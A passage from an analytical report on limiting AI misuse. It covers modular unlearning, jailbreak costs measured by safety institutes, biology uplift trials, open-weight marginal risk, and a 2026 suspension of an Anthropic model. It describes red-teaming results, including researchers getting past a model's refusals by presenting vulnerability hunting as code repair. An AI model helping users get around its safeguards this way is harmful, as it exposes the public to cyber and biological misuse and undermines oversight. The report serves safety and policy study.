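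They add a small module for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology papers, the virology module always learns from them, but the shared part of the model learns from them only some of the time. After training, the developer can switch off the virology module for the public and leave it on for approved scientists. The main experiment had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, and produced five versions of a model from one training run. These versions performed about as well as five models trained separately on filtered data.

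Using modules could correct a weakness in Anthropic's current arrangement, in which a jailbreak of Fable exposes the abilities of Mythos. The public version would not contain the dangerous part, so a jailbreak could not bring it back.

GRAM also works better than filtering when labelling is imperfect. Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment with labels on only half of the training data, so that a filter would miss many sensitive papers. On the subjects they were trying to remove, the filtered models did as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through training. GRAM did as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through, so it removed more of the ability than filtering did, but still far from all of it.

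GRAM separated the subjects more cleanly as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. But Roland and colleagues tested its resistance to fine-tuning with only about half a million tokens, roughly 1/600 of the number used in *Deep Ignorance*, and they expect a better-equipped attacker to recover some of the ability. They have not tested GRAM on the largest models or checked whether later training, such as teaching a model to chat, would undo the separation. They also warn that abilities that overlap heavily may be impossible to separate. That could be a serious problem for cybersecurity, because their test measured how well a model predicts research papers, not whether it can break into computer systems.

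### How hard it is to defeat hosted safeguards

Developers of hosted models mostly leave the ability in place and try to stop users from reaching it. The UK AI Security Institute tests how well this works by measuring how long its experts need to find a "universal jailbreak", a method that defeats a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests. When the institute published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, its experts had found one for every system they had tested.

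However, they had to work much harder. For requests about biological misuse, the time they needed differed by a factor of 40 between two models released six months apart. The UK government describes this as an increase from minutes to several hours.

The comparison covers only two models and the subject that developers worry about most. The speaker in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, attributes such gains to deliberate investment, for example in separate classifiers, rather than to more capable models. A company that spends less should therefore not expect its next model to be safer just because it is more capable. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the institute has seen less progress in protecting open-weight models.

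Later tests show how unevenly companies have invested in safeguards. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI estimated the cost of reliably getting help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models, and found that it varied by a factor of more than a hundred. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol for less than about $14,000, although a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards had already been reported in June. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were much cheaper to jailbreak.

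The Decoder reports that the UK institute took six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had provided, including tasks with several steps. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept the institute from testing whether the final version worked.

OpenAI could at least make those updates, whereas the developer of an open-weight model cannot recall copies people have already downloaded. A hosted model with a dangerous ability can therefore be harder to misuse than an open-weight model that never learned it. The computing needed to retrain the *Deep Ignorance* models costs less than $100, while defeating the best safeguards in FAR.AI's test costs at least $14,000. This cost gap would shrink or disappear if the attacker had to pay for the training data, and the hosted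 model would be far more useful to the attacker once its safeguards had failed.

The time an expert needs to find a jailbreak is also an imperfect measure of the protection. Someone who is given a working method may need only minutes. The expert's time also doesn't show how often ordinary users get dangerous answers without any special method, which some novices in uplift trials have reported was easy.

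Developers can use both filters and hosted safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues suggest also filtering the training data of hosted models, so that a user who gets past the classifier reaches a model with less knowledge of the filtered topics. Without something like GRAM, a company that did this would not have a more capable version to offer its vetted customers.

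## Was the withheld ability what the misuser lacked?

Even a restriction that nobody can undo prevents harm only if the misuser needed the ability it withholds. Making a biological weapon takes several steps, and someone who fails at any of them has no weapon. If the steps are independent, the overall chance of success is the product of the chances of success at each step. The table gives two invented examples.

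| | Novice copying a known agent | Expert team developing a new one |
|---|---|---|
| Find or design a workable recipe | 80% | 2% |
| Obtain the materials | 50% | 90% |
| Do the laboratory work | 5% | 80% |
| Use the result as a weapon | 50% | 70% |
| **All four steps** | **1%** | **1%** |
| All four, if AI makes the recipe certain to work | 1.25% | 50% |
| All four, if AI makes the laboratory work certain to succeed | 20% | 1.3% |

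The novice and the expert team both start with a 1% chance of success. A model that only writes perfect recipes barely helps the novice, who can usually find a recipe anyway and then fails in the laboratory. The same model makes the expert team about 50 times as likely to succeed. Help with one step can multiply the overall chance of success by at most 1 divided by the chance of succeeding at that step without help. For the novice, that limit is 1.25 for the recipe and 20 for the laboratory work. The same limit applies to how much harm a developer can prevent by withholding the help.

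The steps in a real attempt are not independent, because someone who is good at one laboratory technique is usually good at others, and people who fail can try again. But the obstacle depends on the person, so a developer has to know who the likely misusers are to tell which abilities are worth withholding.

### Election deepfakes

In December 2024, Kapoor and Narayanan published *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, a review of cases that the magazine WIRED had collected from that year's elections around the world. In half of them, nobody was trying to deceive voters. Journalists in Venezuela, for instance, used AI presenters to protect themselves from the government. For each of the 39 deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated the cost of making something similar without AI, for example by hiring a video editor or a voice actor. None of the estimates was more than a few hundred dollars.

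A political operation with a few hundred dollars to spend could already make a fake, so an image generator that refused to depict politicians would hardly have slowed it down.

However, WIRED could list only the fakes that somebody had noticed. The cost estimates are also for one fake at a time, and AI can make a thousand for little more than the price of one. For some misusers, even a few hundred dollars is an obstacle. A man who wants to humiliate a former partner with a fake nude may have neither the money nor the editing skill, so the conclusion about elections does not apply to sexual deepfakes.

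Newer models can also do much more than make a picture. In September 2026, Anthropic reported a test of whether Claude Mythos 5.1, without its safeguards, could run an influence campaign on its own. The score fell within the range that Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, because the test seems to have become too easy and its targets were simulated people. A test on simulated people cannot show whether a campaign would change anyone's vote. If models can run campaigns reliably, though, they supply the labour, which costs far more than a single fake.

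### A virus workflow in a real laboratory

Biology is harder to judge, because researchers have to rely on stand-in tasks. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) described what was then the largest trial in a real laboratory of whether AI helps novices with such tasks. Most of them work at Active Site, a Massachusetts nonprofit that studies biological risks. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76).

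For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked in a laboratory on tasks that resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus that scientists use in gene therapy. Participants also measured RNA and practiced measuring small volumes of liquid accurately. Hong and colleagues told them what to achieve but not how, and made them choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The AI group could use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers.

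Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, meaning that if AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about three times in four.

AI may still have made a difference. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of people would succeed with the internet and 40.4% with AI. So few people in either group succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

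Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI made people 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have slightly lowered the success rate or more than doubled it. For completing all three core tasks, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Even at the top of that range, only about 15% of novices with AI would have completed all three.

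AI did seem to help people get further before they failed. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. It did best at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (P = 0.059). It also succeeded at this step about six days sooner. A misuser with a year might turn that progress into success, but an eight-week trial could not show this.

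In the chat logs, the models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task, which may be part of why AI did not help more. Participants with AI asked for their first materials sooner than those without it but were about as likely to ask for the wrong ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like. Many participants may also have used the models badly. Two in five never uploaded an image, although they could have shown a model a photograph of a failed experiment. But the people who used AI most were no more successful at growing cells than the rest of the AI group.

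These difficulties fit the view that untrained people lack skill more often than knowledge. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a small pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, presents this view.

The trial left out several things that a real misuser would have to do. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and they worked on separate tasks instead of carrying one project through. Half of them came from biological fields. But they could work for only four hours a day, could not study at home and could not ask anyone for help. So the success rates are not estimates of how many terrorists would succeed.

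The comparison between the groups is more useful because the models had no safety classifiers. The gap in performance is therefore roughly the most that a perfect block on biology could have reduced these people's performance on these tasks with these models. For the whole workflow, the gap was too small for the trial to detect.

A small gap could still matter if each success did enormous harm. If 1,000 similar novices tried the core tasks without AI, about 66 would succeed. If AI made them 1.32 times as likely to succeed, about 21 more would. But very few would-be attackers have a stocked laboratory, and the trial did not test whether AI could help them get one.

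### What the forecasters expected

Experts and superforecasters overestimated how many people would succeed and how much AI would help them. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) to predict the result. According to Hong and colleagues, respondents predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks.

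They had some reason to expect more. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virologists on questions about troubleshooting experiments in their own specialties. A co-author of the trial writes in an essay for the evaluation organisation METR (2026) that the trial's result led several people to lower their estimates of the current risk somewhat. He warns that the trial covers only one kind of misuser, a novice who needs help in the laboratory. He also thinks such trials might underestimate AI's real-world effect, since people may take months to learn to use a model well and other companies may take months to build useful tools around it.

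### Questions answered on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), published in the same month, seems to support the opposite conclusion. It tested how well novices could answer difficult biology questions and write programs for biological work. Most of the researchers came from the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio.

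Ten of the 57 participants answered questions from six collections over two months, alternating between tasks with and without AI. Most of these ten had studied subjects such as English, psychology and film. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Each of them typically did one longer task, with or without AI, lasting up to 13 hours.

With AI, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe the AI group as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is the ratio of the odds of a correct answer (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), not the ratio of accuracy. The improvement is still large, although the people with AI got more than four in five answers wrong.

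Novices with AI did better than experts on three of the four collections for which Zhang and colleagues had experts' scores. On the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, novices with AI scored 27.7%, compared with 22.2% for experts and 5.1% for novices without AI. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to 90. The AI models often did better on their own than the novices using them, so evidently many novices were rejecting good answers or asking poor questions.

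The one exception to the pattern, a long virology exercise, is a good example of a missing ingredient. Zhang and colleagues gave both groups the scientific paper that described the method they needed. The group without AI scored 58% and the group with AI 53%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers suspect that AI might have helped most with finding the paper, which participants no longer had to do. The evidence is weak, because only about 15 people did the exercise and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions.

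The study has other weaknesses. Only ten people answered the questions in six of the eight collections. Participants knew whether they had access to AI, and some of the questions were available online. These problems make the exact figure of 4.16 uncertain, but they are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

### Did the safeguards get in the way?

Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with AI had little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the safeguards. This is much weaker evidence against restrictions than it sounds. After each task, participants wrote a paragraph about how it had gone, and the suggested topics did not include safeguards. AI systems then searched these paragraphs for signs of difficulty and found none for the 89.6%. That group would include anyone who got round a refusal but forgot to mention it, and anyone who never triggered a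 safeguard.

The labels also look unreliable. The AI systems recorded a model refusal for 25% of participants in the AI condition, but also for 22% in the condition without AI. The published percentages fit 77 records better than 57 people, so Zhang and colleagues probably counted some people more than once.

When Zhang and colleagues gave the long virology exercise to four models without a human, two of the models refused most or all of it. So safeguards did block some of the most sensitive work, at least for a user who didn't try to get around them. The study supports the narrower conclusion that safeguards in mid-2025 did not stop novices from getting a lot of help with hard biology questions, most of which were harmless in themselves. A safeguard that let those questions through may have been working as its developer intended.

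### How both results can be right

The two studies used many of the same models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so better AI does not explain why one found so much more uplift.

| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 novices | 57 novices |
| Work | Laboratory tasks over eight weeks | Questions and programming, up to 13 hours per task |
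| Main result | 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without completed the workflow | About 17% accuracy with AI and 5% without |
| Estimated effect of AI | 1.42 times the chance of success at a typical task (0.74 to 2.62) | 4.16 times the odds of a correct answer (2.63 to 6.87) |
| Main weakness | Too few successes to detect a moderate effect | Few people, most of whom did only one task |

The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (September 2026) suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. This is the most natural explanation, because a novice can copy a correct answer from a screen but still has to do physical work such as keeping cells alive.

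This explanation is incomplete, because the novices in the laboratory also got bad advice about DNA sequences, which is a digital problem. Yet the largest gain in the computer-based study was on a programming task about breaking a gene into fragments, where people with AI scored 78% and people without it scored 17%. AI can evidently be good at one DNA problem and bad at another that sounds similar. A laboratory task also leaves less room for error, since it may require a dozen correct decisions in a row, and a novice may not notice which one was wrong.

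A novice can do much better on individual questions with AI and still almost always fail at a project that depends on several answers. Suppose a project needs three correct answers, each as hard to get as those in Zhang and colleagues' study, and the novice cannot recognise a mistake. With AI, the chance of getting all three right is 0.17³, or about 0.5%. That is about 40 times the chance without AI, which is 0.05³, or about 0.01%.

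In mid-2025, novices probably lacked laboratory skill and the ability to spot mistakes more than they lacked access to information. Other misusers lack different things. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that experience changed the effect of AI, but they could check this only for growing cells, and they had excluded anyone with much experience.

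The laboratory trial also has little bearing on cybersecurity, where nearly every step takes place on a computer. A hacker can use working attack code from a model without any manual skill.

### What newer models add

Neither study measures what AI can do in late 2026. Developers released four leading models during the laboratory trial, and participants had access to one of them, GPT-5, for only about the last two weeks. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (December 2025) reported that GPT-5 had made a DNA cloning protocol 79 times as efficient. Active Site's participants had struggled with several tasks, including assembling DNA. But an efficient protocol is most useful to someone who can already carry it out, so this result is better evidence of uplift for trained biologists than for novices.

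By June 2026, Claude Mythos 5 could score 56% on the Virology Capabilities Test by itself, about twice as much as novices with AI had managed a year earlier. Anthropic also ran several exercises with people, most of whom used a version of the model not trained to refuse harmful requests. In one, five teams planned a catastrophic biological attack on paper. Each team consisted of a biologist with a PhD, someone with operational experience and a skilled user of AI. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages. The model helped most with delivering and spreading the agent and least with acquiring and producing it. Anthropic had the plans checked, and all of them had critical gaps.

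Acquisition and production include the kind of practical work at which nearly all of Active Site's participants failed. If the model helps least where people need the most help, its help at the other stages matters less. But these teams already included a trained biologist, who might need less help in the laboratory than a novice would. Anthropic also describes no comparison team without the model, so the exercise cannot show how much of the plans the teams would have produced anyway. The chemistry exercise did have a comparison group, but only three chemists worked without the model, while seven worked with it.

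In an Anthropic test involving a beneficial task, six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary engineered fungus that attacks rice. Three of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat every specialist team. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. Independent graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

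This suggests that AI can now sometimes supply scarce expertise, which would matter a great deal to the expert team in the first table. But six teams are too few to be confident, and all of them had the model, so nobody knows whether the specialists would have won without it. Nobody tested the designs in a laboratory either. Anthropic also found that the model was often too optimistic, made errors that would ruin a project if missed, and rarely produced ideas that experts considered new.

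Getting hold of dangerous DNA is another possible obstacle. In Zhang and colleagues' study, both groups scored zero on a task about evading the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders. Mythos 5 did somewhat better on a related test in June 2026. For 2 of 10 dangerous viruses, it designed workable DNA that passed at least one screening method. Anthropic was not confident that these scores would translate into real-world success.

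In August, Anthropic explained that it had blocked most biology requests to Fable 5 because the model could give a malicious user "significant uplift", which it defined as "capabilities they could not find anywhere else". Its published exercises don't support a claim that strong. They show that people who already had scientific training produced better plans and produced them faster, but not that anyone could carry out a plan that would otherwise have failed, or that human experts couldn't have given the same help. This doesn't make the block unreasonable, since there may be no proof until an attack happens.

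In June, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as able to help people with a basic technical background make known weapons, but only because it could not rule this out. In September, it concluded with some uncertainty that Mythos 5.1 did have this ability. It also thought that the model could not replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. If expertise is the limiting factor, withholding expert-level biology could be more useful against a well-funded laboratory than the 2025 trial of novices would suggest.

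### Evidence from real users

Anthropic's records of misuse also suggest that the people involved are not novices. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes five cases between December 2025 and August 2026 in which Anthropic stopped people from using its models in ways that could have supported biological weapons. Two involved researchers who wanted help making dangerous viruses more harmful or more infectious, work that scientists also do to prepare for pandemics. Anthropic did not take the cases as evidence that Claude was currently adding to an imminent biological threat. It was more concerned that people doing research linked to hostile states were routinely getting round its access controls.

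Five cases cannot show who is most dangerous, because Anthropic knows only about the people it caught. But researchers who already work with dangerous viruses probably don't lack basic laboratory skills. AI might instead give them speed, or knowledge from a neighbouring field, and a trial with novices provides little evidence about either.

Bettelheim and Owens cite a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom thought AI already meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. The experts still saw the main danger as making weapons easier to develop for less skilled people and states. Forecasters overestimated AI's effect in the Active Site trial, which is a reason for caution about such opinions, though the models have improved a great deal since then.

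Repeating the laboratory trial with current models would provide better evidence. METR puts the cost of the original at $1.9 million and recommends running a similar trial about every six months, since each takes too long to finish between a model's training and its release. MATS's *Active Site*, which describes a research programme at the organisation, mentions a new 2026 study of novices that will provide chat logs, weekly notebook entries and measurements of each task, but it gives no results. Trials with experts would be more informative about state programmes, but they are harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit, success is hard to define when the goal is a new discovery, and the research itself might produce something dangerous.

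## Do misusers turn to other systems?

A developer that withholds the exact ability a misuser lacks prevents no harm if the misuser gets the same help elsewhere.

The *counterfactual effect* of a restriction is the harm that would have occurred without it minus the harm that still occurs through substitutes. Suppose that criminals would have done $100 million of damage with a particular model, but its developer blocks them and they do $70 million of damage with other tools. The restriction has prevented $30 million of damage, however many requests the model refused. The developer can count those refusals, but it cannot observe the $100 million of damage, which never happened, or the $70 million, which was done using other people's systems. Estimates of the effect therefore rely on indirect evidence, mostly about what other systems can do.

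### What a new model adds

Developers face a similar question about *marginal risk* when they decide whether to publish a model's weights. This is the risk that a release adds to that already posed by other models and tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for assessing marginal risk and applies them to two kinds of misuse.

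| Step | Finding software flaws to attack | Making sexual images of people without consent |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Hackers, from individuals to states | People targeting acquaintances or public figures |
| Risk without open-weight models | Fuzzers and similar tools already help attackers | Photoshop and face-swapping tools already exist |
| Defences without open-weight models | Defenders can find and patch flaws first | Social media companies can take images down |
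| Evidence of added risk | No known cases | Documented cases, some with models tailored to one person |
| Ease of defending against the added risk | Defenders can use the same models | Hard, because the models run on a phone or laptop |
| Uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders keep better access and invest in using it | Existing models stay in circulation whatever developers do next |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open-weight models added little to the danger from automated searches for software flaws but a great deal to the danger from fake sexual images. They also found that six of the seven earlier misuse studies they examined contained incomplete analyses. Researchers might show, for example, that a model gives accurate information about a dangerous pathogen without checking whether the same information is on Wikipedia.

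The conclusion about software flaws is now out of date. It relied partly on there being no known cases in early 2024, and models have become far better at hacking since then. The conclusion about sexual images is probably less outdated, since nobody can take back the models that people had already downloaded. The framework also leaves out the benefits of a release, so a developer cannot use it alone to decide whether to publish.

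Before publishing its gpt-oss models in 2025, OpenAI ran experiments to estimate their marginal risk. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker who could spend a million dollars or more on computing but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They rewarded the larger gpt-oss model for complying with harmful requests until it almost never refused. They also trained it to solve biology problems using a web browser, and trained a separate version on hacking puzzles.

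In biology, the altered model generally did slightly better than the open-weight models already available. On tests that OpenAI ran with the nonprofit SecureBio, it scored about 3 to 5 points higher than the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 with a browser. In cybersecurity, the extra training hardly helped. The model scored below OpenAI's o3 and could not complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that on most of the biology tests, another open-weight model scored about as well as gpt-oss did before the malicious training. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

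OpenAI was testing a product it wanted to release, but Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival models the same malicious training, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous than it was. An attacker could probably have got more out of the rival models than their scores indicate.

Wallace and colleagues also warn that a series of small additions can produce a dangerous model. If each new open-weight model scores four points more than the best one before it, every developer can truthfully argue that its release adds little, but after ten releases the best score has risen by 40 points. The researchers therefore want developers to consider how dangerous a model is in absolute terms as well as how much it adds.

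### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government had a public dispute about whether other models could do what Claude Fable 5 had done. Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9, along with Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials on Thursday evening to share a report on how its researchers had got round Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

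A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. At about 5:30 p.m. the White House sent a letter placing the models under export controls, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States, because US rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export wherever it happens. The controls would have shut out many of Anthropic's own staff. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone worldwide.

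Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, reports that Amazon's researchers found that Fable 5 refused to look for security problems in some flawed code but helped when they presented the task as ordinary repair work. The model had to find the flaws to repair them, so an attacker could have learned from its answers. In one case, according to Anthropic, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

The administration believed that the workaround opened up the full hacking abilities of the stronger model, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* reports that the National Security Agency reviewed Amazon's findings and concluded that users could remove the safeguards. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario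 Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had declined (quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*). A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything and that the first call from the government had contained no details.

Anthropic tested whether other models could do the same. Several weaker ones, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tried, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit. If these tests are right, attackers could get everything the bypass gave them by downloading Kimi.

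Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but outside experts gave it some support. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, reviewed Amazon's report and thought the government had overreacted, but she was not entirely independent because Anthropic had asked her to review it. In an open letter organised by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, about 100 cybersecurity professionals asked the government to lift the controls. They named GPT-5.5 and Kimi among the models that could review code in a similar way. The signatories know these tools well, but their letter is weaker evidence than a repeat of Amazon's test would be.

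The government's evidence is harder to assess. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a congressional committee in July that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call. He referred questions about the analysis to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic says researchers there tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", which is hard to reconcile with the NSA's reported conclusion. Just Security noted during the dispute that the government had not made the order or its reason public. Four members of Congress from both parties requested the technical evaluations on June 18, according to a statement from Sam Liccardo's office, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*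 (2026).

Part of the disagreement may come from different baselines. An official told Axios that the administration did not consider other models a national security threat because they did not reach the level of Mythos. Someone worried about that level would want to know whether the bypass, or a variation on it, also exposed the abilities that made Mythos unusual, such as chaining several flaws into a complete attack without human help. Kimi's ability to find simple flaws would hardly matter to them. Kahn reports that the technique Moussouris described did not expose those unusual abilities. The published evidence therefore supports Anthropic's claim about this bypass, but it does not rule out that the government knew of a worse one.

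On June 26 the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list contained more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* attributes the decision to Anthropic's security commitments, which included giving the government earlier access to its most capable models.

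Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases and sends the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. But Opus 4.8 was one of the models that found the same flaws in Anthropic's own tests. Judging by these tests, the classifier prevented very little harm, although it probably helped get the model back online.

The suspension probably did little to stop attackers from finding ordinary flaws, since they could use other models. It could have prevented more harm if someone had been about to extract Mythos-level abilities from Fable 5. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, mentions reported concerns about unauthorised Chinese access, but these are not evidence of an attack.

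### Scoring a jailbreak against other tools

The two sides had no agreed way to judge how serious the bypass was. Anthropic has since begun drafting a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

The rating combines four scores. *Capability gain* measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, and *breadth* measures how many different attacks it helps with. *Ease of weaponization* reflects how much work remains for someone who already knows the technique, and *discoverability* measures how easily an attacker could learn it. The total sets a minimum level, which reviewers can raise. If the capability gain is zero, however, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets a 0, even if it is well known and works every time.

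Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been serious. Today the flaw is public and every scanner detects it, so a jailbreak that got a model to do the same thing would score 0 because the attacker would gain nothing from it. Amazon's bypass would probably also score 0, if Anthropic's tests of the other models are right.

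Anthropic uses similar reasoning to decide what Fable 5 should refuse. It wants to block searches for flaws that other widely available models cannot find, but sees little point in blocking the rest. This aim is sensible but hard to put into practice. When a user submits new code, nobody yet knows what flaws it contains or which other models would find them, so the classifier has to predict both from the request.

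The score also depends on which tools count as available. A developer whose model has just been jailbroken has a reason to include more of them, since that lowers the score, which is a good argument for having outsiders do the scoring. The baseline also rises with each new model, so the scale shares the weakness that Wallace and colleagues identified in marginal risk. A jailbreak that would have been critical in 2025 could correctly score 0 in 2027 because attackers everywhere have become more capable, so the score is a poor guide to how much danger people are in.

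### How long before a substitute appears

Restricting a new ability can have a large effect at first but almost none once someone publishes an open-weight model with the same ability. Researchers estimate how long this takes by finding an older closed model that performs about as well as the best open-weight model and comparing their release dates.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in cybersecurity capability between open-weight and closed models at six to seven months in October 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's earlier *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

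The gap in general ability seems to be smaller. In May 2026, Epoch AI calculated that it had averaged four months since January on an index that combines many tests. *How far behind is open-source AI?* used a different index, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, and found that the gap had shrunk from nearly ten months in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months.

These figures depend heavily on the tests. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of eight to ten months on tests with private questions and four to six months on tests with public ones. A developer can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the larger figure may be closer to the truth. The smaller gap in general ability is also weak evidence that a dangerous ability will spread in three months, because a model can be close to the best at writing essays and much further behind at breaking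 into networks.

A restriction can delay misusers for less time than any of these gaps, because they don't have to wait for an open-weight model if a rival company offers an equally capable hosted one with weaker safeguards. FAR.AI found that some leading models were far cheaper to jailbreak than others. The delay can also be longer than a gap measured on tests, which leaves out the time people need to notice a new model, get it running and learn to use it well.

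Once an open-weight model has caught up with closed models, its safeguards are unlikely to delay anyone. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks in an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI. Cost may not be much of an obstacle either. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the open-weight models the UK institute tested were much cheaper to run than closed ones.

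Anthropic first restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. If Epoch AI's gap of six to seven months applied to it, open-weight models would have caught up in October or November. Some evidence suggests that they were at least getting close to dangerous abilities by then. On October 29, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3 had built working attacks on six releases of Firefox from security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet sent to users. Each attack cost about $1,000 and required only one click from the victim.

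This does not show that GLM 5.3 could match Mythos Preview, because GLM 5.3 started from a published fix and did not have to discover the flaw. But even when a browser company patches quickly, attackers can read the fix for a short period before users receive it. Restricting Mythos does not protect users during that period if a free model can write the attack.

Uren (2026) had already argued in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that it was too late to keep such abilities away from malicious users. He was writing about a warning that week from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. He is probably right that no company could have withheld these abilities for years. But if anyone can do something useful in six months, the debate is not moot.

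### What defenders did with the time

Anthropic tried to use those months through Project Glasswing, which gave defenders early access to Mythos Preview. Arms Cyber, a security company, describes it as a $100 million programme that gave 11 major technology companies the chance to patch flaws before attackers had anything comparable. By May, the participants had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in important software.

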